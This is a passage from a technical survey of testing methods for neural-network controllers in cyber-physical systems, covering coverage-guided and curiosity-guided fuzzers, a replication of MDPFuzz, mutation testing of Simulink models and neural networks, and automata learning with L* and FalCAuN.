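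In the braking example, the second neuron's output rises by one for every metre the car travels once the obstacle is less than 60 m away. If the criterion requires a rise of more than 18 within a second, a car approaching at 15 m/s never meets it, but a car still travelling at 20 m/s and braking only gently does. This criterion therefore separates slow approaches from fast ones, which plain neuron coverage did not.

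FalsifAI runs two loops. The outer loop generates input signals and looks for those that increase coverage. The inner loop starts from one of these signals and searches nearby for a violation by minimising robustness, as an ordinary falsification tool would.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated FalsifAI on 18 neural controllers for three systems (adaptive cruise control, fuel control and a power converter) with six requirements. On six cruise-control networks, with 30 searches each, it succeeded far more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo, the tools that had struggled in the study by Song and colleagues.

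Zhang and colleagues also compared FalsifAI with a version that ignores the neurons and tries to cover the space of input signals. *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes FalsifAI's results on the cruise-control networks as close to or better than this version's, and according to the poster, FalsifAI did not always win. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that neuron criteria guide the search better overall than input coverage. Much of FalsifAI's lead over Breach and S-TaLiRo could come from wider exploration of any kind, which a tester can do without access to the network.

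### How MDPFuzz scores a test

MDPFuzz judges a test by the whole run, without looking inside the network, and an experiment in its paper supports judging whole runs. The researchers forced a CARLA driving agent to steer fully left or fully right in randomly chosen frames. None of 1,000 runs ended in a collision when they changed 1% of the frames, and 11.5% did when they changed half. A fuzzer that looked for single odd decisions would therefore have kept many harmless tests.

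MDPFuzz favours sensitive seeds, picking seed $k$ with probability $E_k / \sum_i E_i$, where $E$ is the sensitivity. It keeps a passing test that earned less reward than its parent or led to unfamiliar states. The states in a run count as unfamiliar if the run's density, an estimate of how common such runs have been so far, is below a threshold $\tau$.

The sensitivity divides the change in reward, from $r$ to $r_\Delta$, by the size of the small shift $\Delta s$ in the initial state $s_0$:

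$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta s \rVert_2}.$$

If the braking agent gets a reward of 10 from a distance of 40 m and 8 from 39.5 m, the seed's sensitivity is $2 / 0.5 = 4$. A seed whose reward falls only from 10 to 9.9 over the same shift scores 0.2, so the fuzzer picks it a twentieth as often. Computing the score takes an extra simulation for every test that enters the pool.

#### The density of a run

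The obvious way to check whether a run is new is to compare it with every earlier run. For driving runs of 100 steps, that took 54 seconds once the pool held 1,000 runs, and 157 seconds at 3,000. MDPFuzz instead estimates how likely the new run is, given the states seen so far. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so the density of the run $s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}$ splits into steps:

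$$p(s_0, \dots, s_{M-1}) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

The last form needs only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. MDPFuzz represents each as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped curves, and adjusts the curves whenever it finds an unfamiliar run. The calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of how many runs came before.

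In the paper's illustration, a new run has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the test enters the pool. After the update, the density around that run rises to 0.048, and the fuzzer no longer counts similar runs as new.

But multiplying so many ratios makes the result unstable. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A run of 100 steps has 99 ratios. If each is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 12,500. A small error in the estimates can therefore make a familiar run look new. This probably explains why Mazouni and colleagues, who later replicated the work, found that most values were close to zero or infinity. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference to their results.

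In its original evaluation, MDPFuzz tested five models for 12 hours each and found 598 crashing runs in total, with more than 80 for each model. It also found more crashing runs than a version without the density check.

### What the replication found

Mazouni and colleagues first tried to reproduce these results with the published code, which differed from the paper and contained several faults:

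| Part of the code | What was wrong or different | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding | The pool stored references to the starts, and the simulator then changed them | The seeds became the final states of earlier runs |
| Cooperative navigation | The code calculated shifted starts but never ran them | Fixing only the first fault would have made every sensitivity zero |
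| BipedalWalker | A check that the mutated test differed from its seed was switched off | About 20% of mutations changed nothing |
| Density formula | The code capped each ratio at 1 | The density could only stay level or fall as a run went on |
| Density updates | The code used the first state for one mixture and 10% of the states for the other | The mixtures recorded only part of each run |
| Version without density | It existed only for BipedalWalker, where it still calculated densities | It ran more slowly than it needed to |

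The cap can make the fuzzer classify a run as new even when the uncapped product is large. For example, if half the ratios in a 100-step run are 0.9 and the rest are above 1, the capped product is about 0.005, which is below the threshold. The original researchers told Mazouni and colleagues that the partial updates were a deliberate compromise between speed and accuracy.

Mazouni and colleagues ran the code with and without the corrections, three times each. On CARLA, MDPFuzz beat the version without density, as the original paper had reported. On cooperative navigation, it did so only when at least one fault remained, which suggests that the faults were already present in the original evaluation. With the code corrected, the version without density found more failures on three of the four tasks. Correcting the mutations in BipedalWalker did not change the outcome.

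They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description, added random testing as a baseline, and extended the tasks to include CartPole, Lunar Lander and a taxi task. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, and the fuzzers used 1,000 of theirs to fill their pools. They repeated each experiment five times, or three for CARLA.

The version without density found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks. With the same number of tests, it found 175% more on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and 33% more on CARLA. MDPFuzz also took more than twice as long on every task except CARLA, where the simulation took longer than the density calculation.

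The CARLA result therefore reversed between the two parts of the study. The new code follows the published formula, without the cap or the partial updates, so those shortcuts may have helped the original version. The reversal could also be due to chance, since there were only three repetitions and no experiment isolated the effect of the shortcuts.

Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the update rate, and none was clearly best, so poor settings are a less likely explanation for the overall result. They recommend the simpler fuzzer, which uses only reward and sensitivity. MDPFuzz's lead in the July 2026 comparison doesn't contradict them, because Kang and colleagues used a version that followed the replication's simplifications.

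There is a good case for the simpler signals because both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. Random testing may still have found a wider range of failures on CARLA and cooperative navigation, where the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. This is only a rough indication, since it comes from two-dimensional projections of the tests, and CARLA tests have 406 dimensions.

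### The Lunar Lander failure map

On Lunar Lander, the exception, all three methods found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and colleagues suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would leave nothing to guide a search. Each test on this task consists of only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push, so they could check this by running 4 million evenly spaced tests.

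About 0.5% of the starts failed, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. The failures were clustered, with a dense region in one corner of the map. A fuzzer that had found that corner should have done much better than random testing, but neither fuzzer did.

Mazouni and colleagues described the result as a limitation of exploring by mutation but did not establish the reason. One possible cause is that a mutated test that crashes goes on the list of results and not into the pool, so the fuzzer never mutates it again. To find more failures in the same cluster, the fuzzer has to return to a nearby seed, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that it will.

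The reward may also have been misleading. In the standard version of the task, firing the engines lowers the reward. A safe landing that uses more fuel therefore gets a lower reward, so the fuzzer keeps it even if the ship was never close to crashing.

### CureFuzz and the curiosity score

CureFuzz, the fuzzer that He and colleagues built, also looks for unfamiliar runs but replaces the density with a cheaper measure. It uses two small neural networks, separate from the controller. The first, $T$, has random weights that never change. The second, $P$, trains during fuzzing to give the same output as $T$ on every state the fuzzer encounters. The curiosity score of a run is the average error of $P$ over its states:

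$$i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} \lVert T(s_t) - P(s_t) \rVert^2.$$

The output of $T$ serves only as a training target for $P$, which becomes accurate on common states and stays inaccurate on rare ones. If most runs so far approached the obstacle at 15 m/s, an approach at 25 m/s will usually have a higher score.

CureFuzz combines this score with the total reward $r$ and a sensitivity $q$, which is the distance between the final states of a run and of a slightly shifted run:

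$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma q.$$

The fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to $E$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance, but the exponentials make it easy to upset. With $\alpha = 1$, a reward of −10 contributes about 22,000, which would far outweigh most curiosity scores.

He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on the five models used in *MDPFuzz*. They filled the pool by random sampling, then ran the fuzzer for 12 hours. The table gives the average number of crashes over five repetitions. Two of the models drive in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating an expert.

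| Model | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on all five models and G-Model on four. On cooperative navigation, many of G-Model's crashes started with the agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. Computing CureFuzz's curiosity score took about a hundredth of a second or less per test, while computing MDPFuzz's density took up to a second.

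Removing curiosity from CureFuzz cut the number of crashes by 44% to 84% and left it much worse than MDPFuzz on four of the five models. This is hard to reconcile with the replication, in which a similar fuzzer, guided only by reward and sensitivity, did at least as well as MDPFuzz. The two fuzzers measure sensitivity differently and weight reward differently when picking seeds, so CureFuzz without curiosity may simply be a weak fuzzer.

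Another reason for caution is that He and colleagues reused the published MDPFuzz package, in which Mazouni and colleagues found faults, for their baseline and for generating mutations. The comparison on cooperative navigation is the most doubtful, because MDPFuzz may have been mutating final states there.

CureFuzz did less well in later comparisons. It found fewer crashes than random testing in all three of Kang and colleagues' environments and needed more tests than random testing on two of Lin and colleagues' four tasks. Both studies tested the whole fuzzer, so neither measured how much the curiosity score contributed. In Kang and colleagues' study, CureFuzz's crashes in CARLA did start from more varied conditions than those found by random testing, which fits the score's purpose.

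### When reward or robustness is enough

Reward works well as a guide when it measures how close a run came to failing. In MountainCar, where the agent loses a point at each step and the limit is 200 steps, a reward of −150 means the agent had 50 steps to spare. This may be why, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, MDPFuzz found a failure in MountainCar much sooner than random testing did, once it had its seeds.

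In CartPole, by contrast, the agent normally earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so every run that lasts the full 400 steps of the replication earns 400, whether the pole barely moved or almost fell. On Lin and colleagues' version of CartPole, MDPFuzz needed several times as many tests as random testing. A flat reward could explain why MDPFuzz did no better than random testing, but not why it did so much worse.

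Yet the fuzzers beat random testing on CartPole in the replication. The sensitivity score may have made up for the flat reward. If a seed passes but the pole falls after 250 steps in a slightly shifted copy, the rewards differ by 150, and the fuzzer will pick that seed often. Seeds far from any failure get a sensitivity score of zero. The replication's algorithm also puts every initial sample in the pool, including those that failed, while Lin and colleagues started from passing tests only.

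Robustness can also be flat when the requirement involves continuous quantities. When the braking requirement covers both distance and final speed, as in the earlier example, the robustness is exactly 0.1 whenever the car comes to a complete stop more than 1.1 m away. A fuzzer would score stops at 3.2 m and 2.1 m the same, so it would discard the closer run.

The tester can fix this by dividing each margin by a typical size, such as 10 m for distance and 0.1 m/s for speed. The speed margin becomes 1, and the distance margins become 0.22 and 0.11. The distance margin is now smaller than the speed margin, so the fuzzer keeps the closer run.

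Requirements about separate events, such as gear changes, are harder to repair because there may be no meaningful value between meeting and breaking them. A tester can then spread the runs over the system's possible outputs, which requires no robustness value. Novelty measures such as the curiosity score are also most likely to be worth computing in this situation, particularly if the simulator is slow and the score takes a fraction of a second.

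A few hundred random tests can show whether the signal varies between runs. If nearly all the passing runs have the same reward or robustness, the tester should change the signal before starting a fuzzer. Even a signal that varies can lead the search away from a fault. On the braking controller, a search that follows robustness will move toward short distances and high speeds, away from the fault between 70 and 72 m, so random testing may be better for that controller.

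## Changing the controller to grade a set of tests

When a fuzzer finds no failures, the controller may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing can help a tester find out which. The tester puts a known fault into a copy of the controller, runs the same tests on it, and checks whether any fail.

Suppose the braking network passes ten tests, all starting at 12 m/s or less. One of its hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0,\, v - 12)$, responds only to higher speeds. The tester makes a controller mutant by cutting this neuron's connection to the output. If the car never speeds up during a test, the neuron's output is always zero, so the mutant brakes exactly as the original does. All ten tests pass again, and the tester learns that none of them checks a fast approach.

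Neuron coverage would show the same gap, but a single test at 15 m/s and 95 m would close it, even if the car could stop in time without the neuron. The mutant would still pass that test, so the tester would know to look for a fast start where the neuron affects the outcome.

A test kills a mutant if the original passes the test and the mutant fails it. A mutant that passes every test survives. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that they always behave like the original and no test could kill them. The mutation score of a set of tests is

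$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, describe two assumptions that connect this score to real faults. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to it resemble their mistakes. The second is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. There is good evidence for the connection in ordinary software. For example, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a study at Google in which tests made to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

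### Mutants of an explicit controller

*Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues, 2026) reports on mutation testing at DUCO, which makes ventilation systems. DUCO's engineers design controllers in Simulink, where a model consists of connected blocks, and Stateflow, which adds state machines. The mutation tool imitates faults from an industrial bug database by changing details such as a constant, a comparison sign or a block's setting. The table gives the results for three production models.

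| Model | Tests | Mutants | Killed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation stage with output limits | 5 | 89 | 73 | 82.0% |
| PID controller | 21 | 324 | 133 | 41.0% |
| Heating controller (state machine) | 1 | 46 | 44 | 95.7% |

The five tests for the summation stage covered every decision and condition in the model, yet 16 mutants survived. On the PID controller, the best single test killed 130 mutants, and the other 20 tests together killed only three more. Those 20 tests may still catch faults that the tool doesn't imitate, but the engineers have good reason to replace some of them. Running all 21 tests on the 324 mutants took 3.6 hours on a laptop.

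These raw scores still include equivalent mutants, which the engineers had to identify by hand. One common kind came from the block that multiplies a signal by a constant. Switching this block from element-by-element to matrix multiplication has no effect if the constant is a single number. Some of the 16 survivors may therefore not be evidence of weak tests.

### Why a network is harder to mutate

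Changing one weight in a network rarely resembles a mistake that someone could have made, because training adjusts the weights together and nobody types them in. By contrast, an engineer could easily mistype a constant in a block diagram.

Many changes also have almost no effect. Suppose raising one weight by 1% makes the car stop 3 cm closer to the obstacle. The mutant's brake pressure differs slightly from the original's, so the two aren't strictly equivalent, but the mutant passes every test in which the original had more than 3 cm to spare. If the tester instead counted any change in robustness as a kill, almost every test would kill almost every mutant, and the score would be just as useless.

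The tester could put the fault into the training program and retrain the network, but retraining also changes the network by chance. Training usually starts from random weights, and a reinforcement-learning agent tries random actions. Two runs of the unmutated program can therefore produce networks that pass different tests.

### Editing weights and layers

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed 16 mutation operators for neural networks. Eight edit a trained network directly. One replaces a weight $w$ with a random value from a bell curve centred on $w$. Others shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, block a neuron's output, swap two neurons or disable a layer. The remaining eight are applied before training. Some duplicate, mislabel, delete or reorder the training data, or add noise to it. The rest add or remove parts of the network in the training program.

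The experiments used three image classifiers. A large set of images killed mutants too easily for the ordinary score to be useful, so Ma and colleagues counted how many classes of image killed each mutant. They also discarded mutants that misclassified more than 20% of the images the original classifier got right. Sets drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than sets drawn mostly from one class.

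This is a modest success, since a tester could see without any mutants that the second set was lopsided. The score also can't be applied directly to a controller that outputs a brake pressure, because such a controller has no classes to count. Ma and colleagues state that their operators are not meant to simulate human mistakes, so a high score isn't direct evidence that the tests would catch such mistakes.

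### Separating the fault from chance

Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, pointed out that training is random, so retraining even the original program can lower its accuracy. A drop in one mutant is therefore weak evidence that the mutation did harm. Their solution, statistical killing, compares several trained copies of the original with several of the mutant. The mutant counts as killed only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

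Suppose a tester trains the braking controller 20 times normally and 20 times with a fault in the training program, then runs the same test on all 40 networks. Two of the originals fail, and nine of the mutants do. Fisher's exact test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if the fault made no difference. In that case, the 11 failures would be spread randomly over the 40 networks, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them were originals would be

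$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}}.$$

The probabilities for two, one and no failing originals are 0.0138, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to about 0.0155. A two-sided test also includes equally uneven splits in the opposite direction, giving $p \approx 0.03$. This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the test kills the mutant.

If eight mutant networks had failed instead of nine, $p$ would be about 0.065 and the mutant would survive. One network can therefore change the result, so a surviving mutant doesn't prove that the test is insensitive to the fault. A tester who repeats the calculation separately for 100 tests may also find one or two that appear to kill a harmless mutant by chance.

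### Imitating real training faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, defined 35 operators from three studies of mistakes that developers had made, and built 24 of them into a tool. These operators change the training data or program, for example by mislabelling data, lowering the learning rate or choosing a different loss function. The tool also searches for a useful size of fault, because deleting very little of the training data may change nothing, while deleting nearly all of it produces a network that any test would kill.

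Ahmed and colleagues later checked whether such mutants behave like real faults. They used 86 real faults in classifiers and compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that edits trained networks. They trained each version five times. For each test input $t$, they calculated a killing probability: the share of trained copies that got the input wrong when the corresponding original got it right. They then measured how strongly a mutant $M$ was coupled to a real fault $F$:

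$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(K_M(t),\, K_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t K_M(t)}.$$

For example, suppose three inputs kill a mutant with probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and expose the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Adding the smaller probability for each input gives 1.0, and the mutant's probabilities add up to 1.4, so the coupling is $1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71$. The third input doesn't affect the coupling, even though it often exposes the real fault and never kills the mutant. A second measure, similarity, includes this difference by dividing by the sum of the larger probabilities, which gives $1.0 / 2.2 = 0.45$.

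DeepCrime's mutants had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest typical similarity for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour. Separate statistical tests also favoured DeepCrime on both measures. Mutating the training process, as DeepCrime does, therefore seems the better choice, but the mutants are still rough imitations of real faults, since even DeepCrime's best operator had a median similarity of only about 0.25. The study included no controllers, so the advantage may differ in a closed loop.

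### muPRL: training faults in reinforcement learning

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, applied the same approach to reinforcement learning. They examined 2,787 reports and discussions of faults on GitHub and question-and-answer sites, then derived 15 mutation operators. Their tool implements the eight that don't need custom code for each task:

| What the operator changes | What the setting controls |
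|---|---|
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count |
| Number of training episodes or steps | How long the agent trains |
| Start of learning | How long the agent acts randomly before it begins to learn |
| Minimum exploration rate | How often the agent still tries random actions late in training |
| Entropy coefficient | How strongly training encourages varied actions |
| Number of rollout steps | How much experience the agent collects before an update |
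| Network update frequency | How often the agent updates the second network that supplies its learning targets |
| Polyak constant | How far each gradual update moves that second network |

A plausible mistake in one of these settings, such as the discount factor, can have a large effect. Suppose the braking agent receives its only reward for a safe stop after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ at the start. With 0.9, it is worth only about 0.005, so it does little to train the agent to prepare for the stop.

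Thomas and colleagues used four tasks: CartPole, Lunar Lander, parking a car and controlling a simulated humanoid. They trained agents with four algorithms (DQN, PPO, SAC and TQC), though not every algorithm suited every task. They trained each original and each mutant ten times, using the same random-number seeds for both, which produced ten pairs. The two agents in each pair trained on the same sequence of starting states.

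For each pair, they applied Fisher's test to the pass and failure counts over a whole set of tests. A mutant counted as killed if at least half of its pairs showed a significant difference, leaving out pairs in which the mutant did better than the original. The mutation score is the average share of pairs killed. They excluded mutants they couldn't distinguish from the originals on the training starts and mutants that failed more than 90% of the starts the originals passed.

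They then scored a weak and a strong set of tests. For the weak set, they ran 200 random starts on the original agent and kept the 50 that it handled most easily. For the strong set, they trained a separate network for each mutant to predict failures and used it to choose 100 tests. Each was the one that the network predicted was most likely to fail out of 500 random candidates. Sensitivity is the difference between the two scores divided by the strong set's score. The table gives the averages over the operators.

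| Task and algorithm | Weak set | Strong set | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The mutants clearly separated the two sets on Lunar Lander and parking. On CartPole, the DQN agent was so weak that even the easy tests killed most of its mutants, and a mutant that almost any test kills can't show which tests are better. An earlier tool, RLMutation, had the same problem more severely. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, both sets killed at least 82% of its mutants, and its sensitivity never exceeded 0.04.

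Sensitivity can be misleading on its own, though. The humanoid agent trained with SAC has a perfect sensitivity of 1.00 because the weak test set killed no mutants, but the strong set's score was only 0.17.

The comparison also favours the strong set because it contains twice as many tests. Suppose an original passes every test and a mutant fails 8% of them. With 50 tests, the mutant fails four, Fisher's test gives $p \approx 0.12$, and the mutant survives. With 100 tests, it fails eight, $p$ drops to about 0.007, and the mutant is killed. Thomas and colleagues also chose the strong tests to make each mutant fail. Their results show that the mutants can be used to distinguish very easy tests from targeted ones, but not whether they can be used to rank two ordinary sets of equal size, such as one from a fuzzer and one from random sampling.

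### The cost of retraining

Thomas and colleagues evaluated about 1,700 trained mutants. If each took an hour to train, one computer would need about 71 days to train them all. Ahmed and colleagues report that making DeepCrime's mutants took days for several of their classifiers. They cite two studies in which editing trained networks was about 61 and 150 times faster than retraining.

The lower figure comes from *MuFF* (2025), a tool that edits trained networks and checks that the mutants are stable. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it was almost as sensitive to test quality as DeepCrime. That could make it a reasonable compromise, although they didn't include it in their comparison with real faults.

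Editing a trained controller avoids retraining, but the tests still have to be simulated. Running 100 tests on ten copies of one mutant takes more than eight hours if each run lasts 30 seconds. A tester with a slow simulator may therefore have time for only a few mutants, however they are made.

### Is this still mutation testing?

Panichella and Liem doubt that the comparison with program mutants makes sense. They compare training to test-driven development, where the tests are written before the program. The training data acts as the tests, and the training algorithm repeatedly revises the network, which is the program, until it passes enough of them. An operator that mislabels training data changes the tests instead of the program, so using one isn't mutation testing by their definition.

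Edits to a trained network do fit the definition, but Panichella and Liem consider some of them unrealistic. An optimisation algorithm takes the programmer's place, and it would never duplicate a layer. What counts as a small fault is also unclear, because retraining without any change can alter the network more than a deliberate mutation does. They ask researchers to state exactly which part of the system they mutate and which tests they grade.

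Ahmed and colleagues agree that the classical assumptions don't carry over directly, and they respond by measuring how closely mutants match real faults. This addresses the part of the objection that matters most to a tester. If tests that kill mislabelled-data mutants also tend to expose real faults, the score is useful whatever the method is called. So far, the evidence that they do is moderate and limited to classifiers.

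The complaint about training data also applies less to muPRL, because a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own experience instead of learning from labelled examples, and muPRL's operators change settings that a developer chooses. Panichella and Liem regard changes to the training program as ambiguous, because people will use the network that the program produces, not the program itself.

That ambiguity matters in practice because a tester usually has one finished controller, while a retrained mutant represents a fault in how such controllers are made. A set of tests might reliably detect agents trained too briefly but miss the braking fault between 70 and 72 m, which might appear in only one of 20 normally trained networks. By editing the finished controller, the tester could at least grade the tests on the right network, but there is less evidence that such edits resemble real faults.

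### Using mutants to create tests

Testers can also use a surviving mutant to find new tests, much as MoMuT derives tests from mutated timed automata. Kavak and colleagues do this with Simulink models. They use a separate tool to generate many inputs, run them on the original and each surviving mutant, and compare the outputs. An input that produces different outputs can become a new test. If none does, they label the mutant "likely equivalent". The method is often impractical for large models because it needs so many simulations.

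*DeepMetis* (2021) describes a tool that adds inputs to a neural network's existing test set to raise the set's mutation score. The new inputs increased the set's ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. They also exposed mutants that the tool hadn't used to generate the inputs.

For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the closest example is muPRL's strong set, because Thomas and colleagues chose its tests using failures predicted for each mutant. They used them only to evaluate the mutation operators and did not report whether the tests found new faults in the original agents.

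## Learning a substitute model and generating tests from it

Modbat and MoMuT need a state machine, and training a network doesn't produce one. A program can instead try to learn a substitute model from runs of the controller and plant, then generate tests from it. The substitute model runs much faster than the simulator, so a program can search it thoroughly and use the simulator only for the most promising tests. Some substitute models are automata like those Modbat and MoMuT use, while others are equations or decision trees.

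### Learning an automaton from queries

The best-known algorithm for learning an automaton is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) describes L* as alternating between building a candidate automaton and checking it. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query submits one input sequence and returns the system's response. An equivalence query submits a candidate and returns either "correct" or a sequence on which the candidate and the system differ.

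As an invented example, a proximity alarm receives one reading per second, either "near" (n) or "far" (f). It sounds whenever the last two readings were both near. The learner doesn't know this rule and has to work it out:

1. Membership queries show that the alarm is off at the start, after n and after f. The simplest candidate has one state, in which the alarm is always off.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample nn, after which the real alarm is on.
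3. The learner adds n and nn to its table and tries each with another reading. The alarm is off both at the start and after n, so these look like the same state. However, one more n turns the alarm on only in the second case, so they must be different states.
4. The learner therefore adds a column to the table, which records whether the alarm is on after one more n.

| Readings so far | Alarm now | Alarm after another n | State |
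|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | A |
| n | off | on | B |
| nn | on | on | C |
| f | off | off | A |
| nf | off | off | A |
| nnn | on | on | C |
| nnf | off | off | A |

The table contains three different pairs of results, so the new candidate has three states. The rows also give the transitions. For example, nf has the same results as the start, so an f in state B leads back to A. A second equivalence query returns "correct". The process took 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

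A simulator can answer a membership query by running the sequence, but not an equivalence query, because nobody has the correct automaton to compare with the candidate. Testers usually run many sequences and look for one on which the system and the candidate differ. Suppose the real alarm has a fault that makes it cut out after 20 near readings in a row. All 11 membership queries would still give the same results, and a random sequence of 20 readings would expose the fault only about once in a million attempts.

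### FalCAuN: learn, check and run again

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) introduced FalCAuN, which applies this kind of learning to systems with continuous signals. FalCAuN learns a Mealy machine, a state machine that produces an output on every transition.

The tester first has to reduce the signals to a small alphabet. In Waga's experiments on an automatic transmission, the throttle could be only 0 or 100 and the brake only 0 or 325, which gives four possible inputs at each step. FalCAuN divides the outputs into bands at the thresholds in the requirements. For example, checking that the speed stays below 120 requires only two bands, one above 120 and one below.

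FalCAuN then repeats these steps:

1. Learn a Mealy machine from simulator runs.
2. Use a model checker to look for an input sequence that makes the machine break the requirement.
3. If there is one, run it on the real system. If the real system breaks the requirement too, report the failure. Otherwise, use the run to correct the machine.
4. If the machine always meets the requirement, look for a sequence on which the machine and the real system differ. Correct the machine if the search finds one, and stop if it doesn't.

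Waga's main contribution is in step 4, where FalCAuN searches for tests with low robustness instead of trying sequences at random. If the real system can violate the requirement and the machine can't, any test that causes a violation also shows a difference between them. The search therefore directs the learning towards errors in the machine that matter for the requirement.

Waga compared two versions of FalCAuN against purely random tests and against Breach, an ordinary falsification tool. The guided version used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best tests so far. The table gives the number of requirements broken, averaged over ten repetitions.

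| Requirements on the transmission | Number | Random tests | FalCAuN, random step 4 | FalCAuN, guided step 4 | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed stays above a limit in third gear | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Speed doesn't drop suddenly after being high | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| The car stays in a gear for a minimum time | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

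Learning a machine seems to account for most of the improvement over random tests, since the version with a random step 4 did almost as well as the guided one. The comparison with Breach is less even, because FalCAuN had four hours for each group of requirements, while Breach had 15 minutes for each requirement, or at most three hours for any group in the table. FalCAuN also tried only extreme throttle and brake values, which may suit this system.

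A learned machine describes the system rather than one requirement, so FalCAuN can reuse it to check several requirements. On 36 related speed requirements, FalCAuN's guided version and Breach each found violations of 31, but FalCAuN took about 8 minutes on average and Breach took 36.

### False counterexamples

A test that fails on the substitute but passes on the real system is called a false, or spurious, counterexample. To see how common they were, Waga took ten machines that FalCAuN had learned for one group of requirements and checked them against four new requirements. The model checker found 34 counterexamples, but only five broke the requirement on the real transmission. All five concerned the requirement that the speed stay below 90. All 24 counterexamples to the other three requirements were false.

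The experiment skipped the correction in step 3, so it measures how well an old machine can be reused rather than how often FalCAuN reports a false failure. It still shows that a tester should never report a failure found only in a substitute. In the braking example, a substitute might predict that the car stops 0.9 m from the obstacle when it really stops 1.1 m away.

A fuzzer could still use false counterexamples as seeds. The tests for the 90 limit had an average robustness of only 1.1, so most of the false ones probably came close to violating it. Neither Waga nor the ARCH-COMP reports describe using them this way.

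### FalCAuN on neural controllers

FalCAuN has few results on neural controllers. At ARCH-COMP, the yearly falsification competition, it found no violation of SC, the pressure requirement for the steam condenser, in any of its ten runs in either 2025 or 2026. It has no results for the magnet controlled by a neural network. On the conventional transmission, it found a violation of the speed requirement AT1 in all ten runs, after 448 simulations on average, while random sampling never found one.

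One failed benchmark is too little evidence that automata learning doesn't work on neural controllers, especially as random sampling never found a violation in SC either. The settings may have been part of the problem. According to Khandait and colleagues, FalCAuN could set the condenser's input only to 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01, once per second. It therefore couldn't find a violation that needs values in between, and even three choices per second allow about $5 \times 10^{16}$ sequences over 35 seconds.

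The magnet requirement may be hard to express in Waga's version of STL, where each basic condition compares one signal with a constant. The requirement compares the position with a target that changes during the run, so fixed output bands don't capture it directly.

### What the bands cost

The size of the alphabet is a general problem for learned automata. The pole-balancing task CartPole has four state variables. Dividing each into ten bands gives $10^4$ cells, and visiting each cell once would take about three and a half days at 30 seconds per run. The BipedalWalker tests described earlier contain 15 numbers, so the same division would give $10^{15}$ cells. Visiting each once would take about 3 million years at ten runs per second, which is roughly the speed of random testing in that environment.

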